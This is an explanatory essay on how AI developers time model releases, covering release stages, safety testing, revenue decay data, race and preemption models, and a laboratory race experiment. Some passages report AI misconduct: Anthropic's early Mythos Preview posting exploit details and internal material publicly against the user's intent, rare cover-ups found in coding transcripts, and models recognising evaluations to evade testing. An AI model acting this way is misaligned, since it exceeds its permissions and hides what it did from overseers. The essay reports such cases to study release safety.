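# When AI developers release or hold back a model: competition, partners and safety warnings

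## What is a release, and what does a late one cost?

A generative AI model is a computer program that learns from large collections of data to produce text, code or images. The company that trains it, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, is its developer. Once the model is finished, the developer has to choose whom to give it to, when, and after how much testing. Longer testing teaches the developer more about what the model might do when other people use it, but rivals release their own models in the meantime, and the developer may lose customers. The release date often matters to another company too, the distributor, which sells the developer's model or builds it into a search engine, a cloud service or an app.

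A release makes a model available to people outside the developer, whether they are a few selected partners, paying customers or everyone, and it seldom happens all at once. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still starts from this scheme. Solaiman's levels describe who can reach a model, but for questions of timing it helps to follow the stages of a release in their usual order.

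### From finished training to open weights

Training produces a series of snapshots, copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) at successive moments, and a developer can use an early snapshot while training continues. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, therefore often begins before there is a final version to release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this differs from use by customers. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permissions that no customer's system gets, such as changing experimental code or starting training runs. Outsiders learn about a released model from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, but internal use gives them no such signals.

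The line between internal and external use is also blurred. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), "deploy" can usually mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly include internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) add that a model already on sale may also do sensitive work inside the company. They cite Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not put on general sale. A developer that keeps a model from customers still benefits from it, so lost sales overstate what the developer loses by waiting.

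The developer may next choose a restricted release, which gives access to selected users but not yet to the public. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced on 7 April that a small number of partners would get the model for cybersecurity use only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives both dates. Restricted and general release can also happen together. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which blocks fewer of them.

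Most paying customers use a model through an interface, with their software sending requests to a model that runs on computers the developer controls or rents. This lets the developer enforce rules of use, watch for abuse and revoke access, which is why *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends it as an early stage of release. A developer that starts with a few customers on a hosted model can update or shut down every copy with little disruption if a fault appears, and can widen access as confidence grows.

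A distributor's product adds a company between the developer and the user. A developer can use several release routes at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model, which the company offered as a hosted service, inside a web application and as a download. Where the distributor is a separate firm, the developer can still cut off its access to the model, but doing so breaks a product that the distributor has built and sold.

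The last step in releasing a model is to open its weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes downloadable models, whose weights anyone may copy while the developer withholds other parts such as the training data, from fully open ones, where everything is public. The difference matters little for the release decision, because in both cases the copies run on other people's machines and the developer cannot monitor, repair or recall them.

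Only that last step is strictly irreversible. A developer can close an interface within a day, and Anthropic did so on 12 June 2026, when it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US government export-control directive (Bike4Mind, a software vendor, archived the notice in *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). Closing access stops future use but doesn't undo what a model has already done, even if it was only deployed internally. Early versions of Mythos Preview, working inside Anthropic, posted details of a security exploit on public websites and put internal technical material on a public page against the user's intent.

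### What safety testing looks for

The testing window is the time between finishing a model version and releasing it, when the developer tests it for safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists seven areas of testing, including general capabilities and the model's own welfare. The most serious tests concern catastrophic misuse. Anthropic asks, for instance, whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known chemical or biological weapon, and, as a higher threshold, whether it could replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel one. Experts try to extract such help and rate what they get from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Anthropic also gives the model automated laboratory-design tasks.

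Other tests measure how well the model finds and exploits software flaws, how often it complies with harmful requests, and whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack it while it acts for a user. The alignment assessment checks whether the model, without being asked, deceives users, evades oversight, exceeds its permissions, or deliberately underperforms in a test.

A developer publishes these results in a document called a system card. Anthropic issues one with each model release, covering the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the reasons for the release decision. It also publishes periodic risk reports covering all its models. A card is the developer's own account. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, though outside groups, including the nonprofit evaluator METR, also tested the model. A card can be corrected after release. Anthropic's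 *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, had a list of corrections by 11 June, including fixes to wrong model names on several figures.

How much a developer learns in a given testing period depends on what it is looking for. Anthropic described a test of Mythos Preview that fell short. The company held the model back for 24 hours before letting staff use it in tools that act on its systems, while a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. One replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

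Anthropic gave several reasons for the miss. Its automated tester could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions. The worst behaviours were rare, so finding them took a great many transcripts. Limiting access to a small group kept the test safe but meant it lacked the variety of real work, and a one-day deadline focused attention on the most blatant failures. More time would fix some of these problems but would help less with rare behaviours. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of its coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, someone reviewing 100,000 ordinary transcripts would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing even one case. Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour find it more often, provided the model does not recognise them as tests.

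That condition has become harder to meet. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internal workings suggested that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Testing can therefore end without answering the main question. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

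### How fast a model loses its customers

A longer window may reveal more, but a developer that releases later than it could can lose revenue, users or position. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured the revenue loss in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* by following the sales of individual model versions on OpenRouter, an online marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Buyers there change models by editing one string of text in a program, and they pay the developer's posted price plus a small fee. The researchers rebuilt weekly figures for 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, using archived copies of the marketplace's public pages and, for the most recent weeks, its own data feed.

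A version in this study is one fixed set of weights, so its capability cannot change after launch, and its price rarely changes. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the tokens each version processed (the fragments of text that developers count to measure use) by the posted prices, then divided the result by all paid revenue on the platform that week. They then selected 62 frontier versions that were in the top tenth of those on sale by capability at launch and could be observed for at least 26 weeks. Because buyers need a little time to adopt a new version, they counted time from four weeks after its launch.

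Twelve weeks later the median frontier version had lost half its revenue share. It had lost three quarters after twenty weeks and about 96 percent after a year. A regression that tracks each version against its own past gives an average decline of 0.070 log points a week, which means that each week's share is about 93 percent of the previous week's. At that rate a share halves in ten weeks, slightly sooner than the median version's twelve.

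A model's weights do not degrade over time, so it must lose share because of what else buyers can get. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the lost share to newer versions from rival developers. This is hard to confirm by comparing months with and without rival releases, because rivals release something almost every month. Four well-known versions that the study examines closely each faced between 48 and 74 comparable rival releases in their lifetimes. In the few four-week windows without one, shares fell almost as fast as in the rest (0.24 log points against 0.26).

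To attribute a version's lost share, Zhang and colleagues assume that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, keep a constant appeal. When that group's share falls, the alternatives as a whole must have become more attractive, and the data show which versions gained. For 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, rivals' newer versions accounted for 84 percent of the average loss, the developer's own newer versions for 14 percent, and price changes on older versions for none.

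The estimate depends on this assumption. Rivals account for 76 to 90 percent of the decline with reference groups of 12 to 45 weeks, but only 53 percent at 52 weeks. If customers tend to stay with one developer when they upgrade, a developer's own successors account for about a third of the decline, and rivals remain the larger cause. The two causes are hard to separate, even in the sharpest collapse in the data. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80 percent of the platform's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its own successor's launch, but comparable rival models came out in the same weeks. Four fifths is therefore a fair central estimate for the rivals' part, though there is considerable doubt about how much of the decline developers cause themselves.

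A second study of the same marketplace supports the same conclusion for models with open weights. According to *State of AI* (2026), two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek accounted for more than half of all open-model traffic in late 2024, but by the end of the study period no open model had more than a quarter.

### A release six weeks late

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much revenue share a developer loses if it finishes a frontier model today and releases it six weeks later without improving it. Six weeks is a realistic interval. It is the time that passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its release to partners, and also the length of Anthropic's training delay in late 2026. At 0.070 log points a week, the decay over six weeks is 0.42, and 1 − e^(−0.42) is 0.34. The late model therefore starts with about 34 percent less revenue share than it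 would have had on time.

The calculation assumes that rivals go on improving at their average pace whatever this developer does, and that buyers take up a late model as readily as a punctual one. It also assumes that a model on the shelf loses appeal as fast as a model on sale. This is the weakest point, because the measured rate includes share that versions lose to their own developer's later models. The demand model that Zhang and colleagues estimate offers a check. It predicts a version's decline from two quantities, how strongly buyers respond to capability and how fast the capability of the alternatives grows:

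annual decline = 2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03 ≈ 2.78 log points

The first number is how much demand responds to one standard deviation of capability, the last is how many standard deviations the frontier advances in a year, and 0.016 is the average share of a frontier version in its first year. At this rate, the share falls by 27 percent of its starting value in six weeks. A range of 27 to 34 percent probably states the result better than either figure alone.

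In a market of constant size, a late model's sales after release would match what they would have been by then anyway, so the developer would lose only the first six weeks of sales. Under steady decay, those weeks also account for 34 percent of the version's lifetime revenue. But this market is growing. Paid revenue on the platform rose about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so a late model gets a smaller share of a larger total. At that growth rate, its opening revenue would be only about 10 percent lower than if it had launched on time. Zhang and colleagues consider the platform's growth unrepresentative. At the slower growth rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the shortfall is between 22 and 25 percent.

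The effect of a delay also depends on the type of work. In programming, which makes up half of the platform's classified traffic, a frontier version's share of use declines by 0.081 log points a week, so a six-week delay reduces that share by 38 percent. In role-play, the share declines by 0.024 log points a week, and the same delay reduces it by 13 percent. The study finds no decline in translation over the first year.

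The loss of starting share depends largely on the model going unimproved during the delay. If the developer goes on training during the six weeks and the model gains as much as its rivals do, the starting share is intact and the developer has only postponed its sales. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a version from the capability that a developer carries into its next versions, such as data, methods and infrastructure. A version loses 3.2 log points of value a year, while a developer's lead in capability loses only 0.5 to 0.7. The extra revenue that comes with the lead shows no measurable decay within a year, though that estimate is imprecise. By this evidence, a developer that releases one version late loses a good part of that product's earnings but much less of its standing. Those earnings still matter a great deal. With a gross margin of 60 percent and training runs costing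 between $0.1 billion and $1 billion, a frontier version has to reach annualised revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to pay for its own training.

These findings describe buyers who can leave at will. OpenRouter's customers are mostly builders of software agents and applications, and many of them use several developers' models at once. In the study, their adjustment to a new model still has a half-life of five and a half weeks. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which have to validate a new model within their own systems before they move. Zhang and colleagues expect these companies' spending to shift more slowly, so 34 percent is likely to be too high for a developer that depends on such contracts.

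The marketplace data also leave out developers' own consumer products, such as chatbot apps. An old version's traffic falls at least as fast there as on the marketplace, because the developer usually makes the new model the default on the day of release. Those users move to the new version and remain customers. If the new model is six weeks late, they keep using the old one, and the developer loses only those who switch apps in the meantime. Marketplace data don't show how many do.

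### How soon one release follows another

Developers choose their release dates partly in response to their rivals, which a fixed rate of decay ignores. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues model this as a game between two identical developers, using their own estimates of demand. Each month, each developer either releases a version at the current frontier or lets its existing version age. A release has a fixed cost, which represents evaluation, safety work and preparations for serving customers. By comparing the cost of training runs with the developers' combined revenue, they estimate that one release costs between a few tenths of one percent and a few percent of the market's annual revenue.

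| Cost of a release (% of the market's annual revenue) | Releases per developer per year | Median months from the rival's release to one's own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 to 3 | no stable pattern | no stable pattern |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 5 |

Each developer responds to the other within one or two months when releases cost little, but takes five or six months when they cost a lot. When the cost is between 1 and 3 percent, each developer's best response keeps changing with the other's, so the game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies. This is awkward because the plausible costs cover exactly this range.

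Where an equilibrium exists, the two developers never release in the same month, because getting ahead gains a developer more market share than falling behind loses, so neither is content to stay level. In a market where each leading developer has a 27 percent share, one that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability, about fifteen weeks of progress at the frontier, rises to 46 percent, while one that falls equally far behind drops to 14 percent. Economists call this a preemption game because each firm moves earlier than it would alone to keep the other from moving first.

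Actual releases come closer together than the game allows. Anthropic led the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks, and its eight frontier versions came out a median of one week after a rival's. The game could not produce a one-week gap, because it moves in whole months and has only two players. Chance explains part of the gap, because developers release models often. But the study counts 22 frontier versions from other developers in those weeks, and a date picked at random would typically fall three to four weeks after the latest of them. The shorter gap suggests that firms time their launches by each other's, although eight releases are a small sample.

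Zhang and colleagues also compare the game's outcome with two alternatives. A cartel of the two developers would release less often than competitors do, and a planner who counted buyers' gains as well as profits would release more often. At the lowest cost, the cartel would release four times a year, competitors six times and the planner twelve times. The planner doesn't count any harm that models do, so this comparison cannot show that developers test for too long. The game also leaves out the time that testing takes. Its developers pay for safety work in money and release at the frontier in the same month, whereas a real developer that tests for six weeks releases a model that is six weeks old.

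## Why does competition hasten release?

Firms in a preemption game move earlier than they would alone, which can shorten testing. In a simple example, two developers have each finished a model of equal quality. Each can release today, with a 10 percent risk that its model fails badly, or test for six weeks and cut the risk to 2 percent. If both release today or both wait, each earns 70. Otherwise the first to release earns 100 and the second earns 40. A developer whose model fails loses an amount L in compensation, repairs and lost business. In this first version of the example, the other developer loses nothing from that failure.

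Let L be 100. The expected cost of failure is then 10 for an untested model and 2 for a tested one, and a developer can expect these net earnings:

| | The rival releases now | The rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 60 | 90 |
| Test for six weeks | 38 | 68 |

Releasing now earns a developer 22 more in both columns. Both developers therefore release now and get 60 each, though each would get 68 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each player's best choice, whatever the other does, leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen otherwise.

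The same reasoning works for any L. Releasing now adds 30 to a developer's revenue, which rises from 70 to 100 if the rival tests and from 40 to 70 if it doesn't. It also adds 0.08L to the expected cost of failure. Releasing now is therefore the better choice if 0.08L is less than 30, which means L is below 375. However small L is, both developers would still be better off if both tested, because neither loses revenue when they wait together. If L is above 375, each developer tests out of self-interest, and competition doesn't hasten release.

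The numbers in this example are invented. In it, a developer that tests while its rival releases loses 43 percent of its revenue, more than the 27 to 34 percent estimated from the marketplace data for a six-week delay. If the loss were in that lower range, the threshold for L would fall to between 240 and 300.

### When a developer can choose any date

The example allows only two release dates. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can move at any moment. Each firm can adopt a new technology once. Waiting makes adoption cheaper, but the first firm to adopt gains more than the second, so each also has a reason to hurry. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) explains the argument in an accessible way.

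The analysis works backward from the second adoption. Once one firm has adopted, the other can no longer be first, so it waits to adopt until the cost has fallen enough to justify the smaller gain of adopting second. Both firms can foresee this, so each can work out what it would earn as leader or follower for every possible date of first adoption.

At very early dates the technology costs so much that a firm earns more by following than by leading. Later the leader's payoff overtakes the follower's, and it keeps rising for a while as the cost falls. A firm certain of going first would wait until that payoff peaked. But its rival would rather lead slightly before the peak than follow, so each firm tries to move before the other, back to the date when leading and following are worth the same. One firm adopts then, the other adopts much later, and both earn only what a follower earns. This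 is the "rent equalization" in the title of Fudenberg and Tirole's paper, which found that it holds for two firms but not in general for more. Steg also proved that a game played on fixed dates, such as days, approaches this outcome as the dates get closer together, provided both firms use the same strategy.

Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, call such entry "excessively" early, meaning much earlier than a monopolist would choose. Their example is Apple and Samsung deciding when to launch a phone. Each could sell a better phone by waiting, but the first to launch may win loyal customers.

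In the two-developer example, the risk of failure takes the place of the falling cost. Suppose that the risk drops steadily from 10 to 2 percent over the six weeks, that the developers can release on any day, and that L is 1,000, far above the threshold of 375. The first to release still earns 100. The second earns 40 and, having lost the race, finishes its tests. If both plan to release on the last day, either can move one day earlier, gain 30 in revenue and add only about 2 to its expected cost of failure. The rival can then move a day earlier still. The leader's expected earnings at a risk of p are 100 − 1,000p, and the follower's are 40 − 20 = 20. These are equal when p is 8 percent, a week and a half into the tests. Each developer then expects to earn 20, whereas each would have expected 50 if both had finished testing.

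A free choice of dates therefore makes the problem worse. When there were only two dates, a developer had to give up all its testing to get ahead, and an L of 1,000 was more than enough to deter it. With many dates, it can get ahead by giving up one day of testing at a time. By the same calculation, if L is 750 or less, developers keep undercutting each other until the release date is today.

This result depends on a one-day lead being worth as much as a six-week lead, which is hardly realistic for AI models. Buyers on the marketplace took weeks to adjust to a new version, so a one-day lead would win few of them. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, if the gain from moving first is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late and at the same time, and both prefer it. Competition shortens testing most where customers switch quickly and then stay.

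### Trading safety for speed

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms that move early lose money but endanger nobody. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes safety in its model of a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

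Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases a disaster is now likelier by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

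s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and a disaster is as likely as not. With five teams its probability is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity it is zero.

A larger μ also makes the race safer, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. More surprisingly, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, and it is also two thirds if they learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Today's developers can follow each other's test scores and sales from week to week, so they are closer to the informed teams.

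The race in this model has one finish and the winner takes everything that matters, whereas companies release commercial products one after another. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the argument to companies that sell AI systems. If one company spends less on safety in order to move faster, its expected position improves at its rivals' expense, which gives them a reason to do the same. Once every company has cut back, their relative positions are about the same as if none had, but all of them are building riskier systems. Askell and colleagues compare this with a price war, which also leaves the companies worse off. Customers gain from a price war, but unsafe products can hurt both customers and people who never bought them.

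Their argument assumes that releasing early brings an advantage, which they accept may not be true. A later company can learn from the first one's research and from how the market reacted, and it may know better what regulators will require. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, found the opposite of the predicted effect when following is more profitable than leading, with firms entering too late.

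Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, judged that first movers had a large advantage, though they would have to keep spending on distribution and marketing to hold it. Marketplace data collected since then show leads shrinking within weeks, so taking the lead once is worth less than it seemed in 2023. But Askell and colleagues had also considered a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead with no end point. In such a race, short-lived leads don't remove the pressure to release, because it returns with every release.

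Competition policy faces a trade-off over the number of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is usually safer with fewer teams. Vipra and Korinek thought that a concentrated market might let developers take more account of safety risks, but they also expected it to raise prices and spread the faults of a few models throughout the economy.

### When a catastrophe would hurt both developers

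So far a failure has cost only the developer that caused it. One might expect a danger to everyone to slow the race down, since no developer could escape it by losing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. Two players race to deploy an AI system of value V that is safe with probability π. Deploying it costs I. The follower gets a share S of the value, and a catastrophe costs each player D, whoever caused it. The payoffs are:

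Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to be first whenever leading pays more than following. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when one sets them equal. What remains is the value above which both players race:

V* = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear in it, so the severity of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the values of V at which players race even though the leader's own expected payoff is negative. This region grows with D, because a larger D lowers the expected payoff from deployment but doesn't change the value of V at which racing begins.

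The algebra is correct, but it applies only to a narrow case. Tan compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy now, so π is the same in both payoffs. In that comparison, holding back changes who causes the catastrophe but not its probability.

Suppose that, in the two-developer example, the private cost L is replaced by a catastrophe that costs each developer D. Suppose also that only the first release is dangerous, and that if one developer holds back, the other will release today with the same 10 percent risk. A developer then expects 100 − 0.1D from releasing first and 40 − 0.1D from holding back. D cancels, as Tan says, so the developer releases first.

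Now suppose that each model carries its own independent risk, and that testing a model reduces that risk. If both developers release now, the chance that at least one model fails is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If one of them tests, it is 11.8 percent, and if both do, 4 percent. Testing therefore lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 7.2 percentage points if the rival releases now, and by 7.8 points if the rival tests too. Either way, the developer that tests gives up 30 in revenue. Whatever the rival does, testing is the better choice if D is above about 417, and releasing now is better if D is below about 383. Between those values, each developer does best by copying the other. A large enough shared harm restrains both developers here because testing removes part of the risk.

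The second version more closely resembles most commercial releases, since one developer's launch seldom stops another's. Tan considers a race for a system so powerful that the loser gets almost nothing. Some ordinary releases still resemble the first version. If an attacker needs only one capable model and a rival already sells one, a developer that withholds its own removes little of the danger.

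In other models, the prospect of shared harm can also lead players to hold back. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the players in the RAND study choose before the race begins and those in Tan's model are already in it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the danger depend on how far the leading firm has pushed the technology. Firms that stop avoid all further risk and keep the profits from what they have built, so the prospect of disaster can lead both to stop if each immediately sees what the other does.

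D also reappears in Tan's own analysis when one player trusts its own precautions more than its rival's, but there it speeds up the race. Leading is then worth an extra D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". A developer that puts its own risk at 2 percent and its rival's at 10 percent would add 0.08D to the value of going first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The reasoning holds only if going first prevents the rival's system from being used. If the rival releases anyway, an early launch adds the developer's risk to the rival's.

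Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a liability that only the leader pays, so it does not cancel out. A planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice, and Tan shows that a liability of 2D, twice the cost of the catastrophe, makes the leader wait as long as the planner would. Tan concedes that no company could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but smaller sums still raise the threshold for deployment. To ensure the money is available, the developer would deposit it in advance and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate.

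This deposit doesn't quite match the equations. In the equations, the leader pays only if the system fails, but it would lose the deposit for any uncertified deployment, even a harmless one. Because that loss is certain, the deposit can be much smaller than a penalty charged only on failure. It need only equal the expected loss to both players, 2(1 − π)D, which is a fifth of D when the risk of failure is 10 percent.

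The second remedy is to share the prize. If leader and follower split the value equally, V* becomes infinite and nobody gains by being first. One way to share it is through a windfall clause, an agreement to pass on part of the profits from very successful AI.

Both remedies work in the original example, where L is 100 and releasing now was better by 22. If a regulator adds a penalty of more than 275 for a failure, L rises above 375 and each developer tests. Testing also becomes the better choice if the first developer to release must give more than 22 of its revenue to the second, and this payment is due whether or not a failure occurs.

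### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that players calculate, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them up and had each play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also earned more in that round. If both players chose the safe move, they got 1 unit each, and if both chose the unsafe move, they got 2 each. If only one chose the unsafe move, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

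From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it. But a winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

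At the highest risk, a player who must either always move safely or never do so does best by copying the rival. If the rival always moves safely, a player who does the same can expect 59 units, and one who never does can expect only about 12. If the rival never moves safely, staying safe brings 5.4 units and being reckless brings 6.8. Recklessness is therefore better only if the rival is reckless too, whereas in the two-developer example with L at 100, releasing now was better whatever the rival did.

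Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which did not support them. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but about 56 percent of moves were unsafe in both groups. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play, and it did not. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. This low-risk group played unsafe 64 percent of the time, but the difference is not significant in regressions that control for personal traits. In addition, 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups.

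The findings behind the paper's title came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing these results. Their main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round on. The clearest pattern is that players answered a rival's unsafe move with their own, which more than doubled the odds of an unsafe move in the next round in a regression without interaction terms. The effect is highly significant in that regression but narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the type of model the researchers had registered.

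The evidence that falling behind in the race drives people to take risks is much weaker, and it doesn't establish the effect. In one regression, players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe, with p = 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. When the researchers left out the player's first-round choice, p rose to 0.113. Both results apply only to rounds that followed safe moves by both players. In the simpler regressions, players who were *ahead* played unsafe slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

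The experiment has further limits as evidence about firms. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison with people playing alone, and the higher immediate pay for unsafe moves could explain many of them. Unsafe players could hurt only themselves, so the game doesn't test Tan's argument about shared harm. At a developer, managers, lawyers and engineers decide on a release over weeks, with billions of dollars at stake, while these participants had two minutes for each move and could earn a bonus of at most £5. The game does make it plausible that people match a rival's risk-taking even when the risk is their own, but evidence from companies is needed to establish whether they do the same.

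### What a developer can gain by testing

Competition to be early doesn't lead every industry to sell dangerous products. Askell and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with the example of pharmaceutical companies, which also gain by reaching the market sooner. They argue that in older industries regulation, liability and customers already make a company pay for much of the harm it does. Companies still race, but they can't profitably go below a certain standard.

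In the two-developer example, court awards, lost contracts and stricter regulation after an accident all raise L, the cost of a failure. Once L passes 375, a developer tests even without an agreement with its rival. Demand for reliability can also encourage testing by raising the revenue from a tested model. If L is 100, testing is the better choice when buyers will pay a premium above 22 for a tested model. Customers who can change models by editing one line of text can leave an unreliable developer as quickly as a late one.

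Askell and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough for AI. Most buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model before they use it, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Learning from accidents is a poor alternative if the first accident could be a catastrophe. Developers also have trouble measuring the danger. In the example, both developers know that six weeks of testing cuts the risk from 10 to 2 percent, but a real developer may not know either number, and an overconfident one will see little reason to wait.

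How much a harmful product damages its developer's reputation and sales also depends on who gets hurt. Customers will soon leave a coding tool that deletes their files, but a model's paying users may notice nothing when it helps a criminal attack a hospital and harms people who never bought it. Liability could give developers a reason to prevent such harm if a court can trace it to one developer, which is difficult when the damage is diffuse, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online.

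Even a perfect court could take no more than the developer has. If a developer in the example is worth 300, a failure can cost it at most 300, however many people are harmed. Because 300 is below 375, the developer releases now.

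## Has competition shortened safety testing?

If developers respond to rivals as these models predict, testing windows should have shrunk as more companies reached the frontier. At OpenAI, which has the fullest record, they shrank between 2023 and 2025, from about six months for GPT-4 to one week for the main risk tests of GPT-4o and a few days for some testers of a later model, o3. Showing that competition caused this is much harder. Some figures come from OpenAI's documents and others from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and they are not all measured from the same starting point.

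### GPT-4's six months

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after the model finished its initial training in August 2022. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, though another version of the same passage gives eight. Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into Bing Chat five weeks before the launch.

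OpenAI also used those months to improve the product. A forum post, *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, argues that a developer needs months anyway to turn a raw model into a useful product, and that testers can work during that time without delaying the release. The system card partly supports this. OpenAI trained the model on human ratings of its answers, which taught it both to refuse harmful requests and to follow ordinary instructions better. The released model complied with disallowed requests 82 percent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and people preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70 percent of prompts. Since the same work made the model both safer and more appealing, six months is better read as an upper limit on how long OpenAI delayed the release for safety.

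The long window also did not ensure that outsiders tested the model people would use. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money or computers, and found it ineffective at these tasks. But OpenAI had given the center only earlier versions, which it could not train further. The final version could handle longer texts and solve some problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that the center would have to test it before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

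The card also covers "acceleration risk", OpenAI's term for the danger that a launch sets off a race in which safety standards fall, bad norms spread and powerful AI arrives sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason for taking six months before the launch. It also asked people with good records in forecasting competitions how changing GPT-4's launch date, publicity and method of sale would affect measurable signs of racing. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

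OpenAI did not wait the further six months, and gave no reason for rejecting the delay. It said it doubted the value of quiet publicity because recent launches had shown that it has limited effect when a product offers new abilities that anyone can use. OpenAI didn't say how large an effect the forecasters expected, and it described the method as experimental, so we can't tell from the passage how much another six months would have slowed the race. The passage does show that OpenAI considered how its launch date would affect other developers before choosing it.

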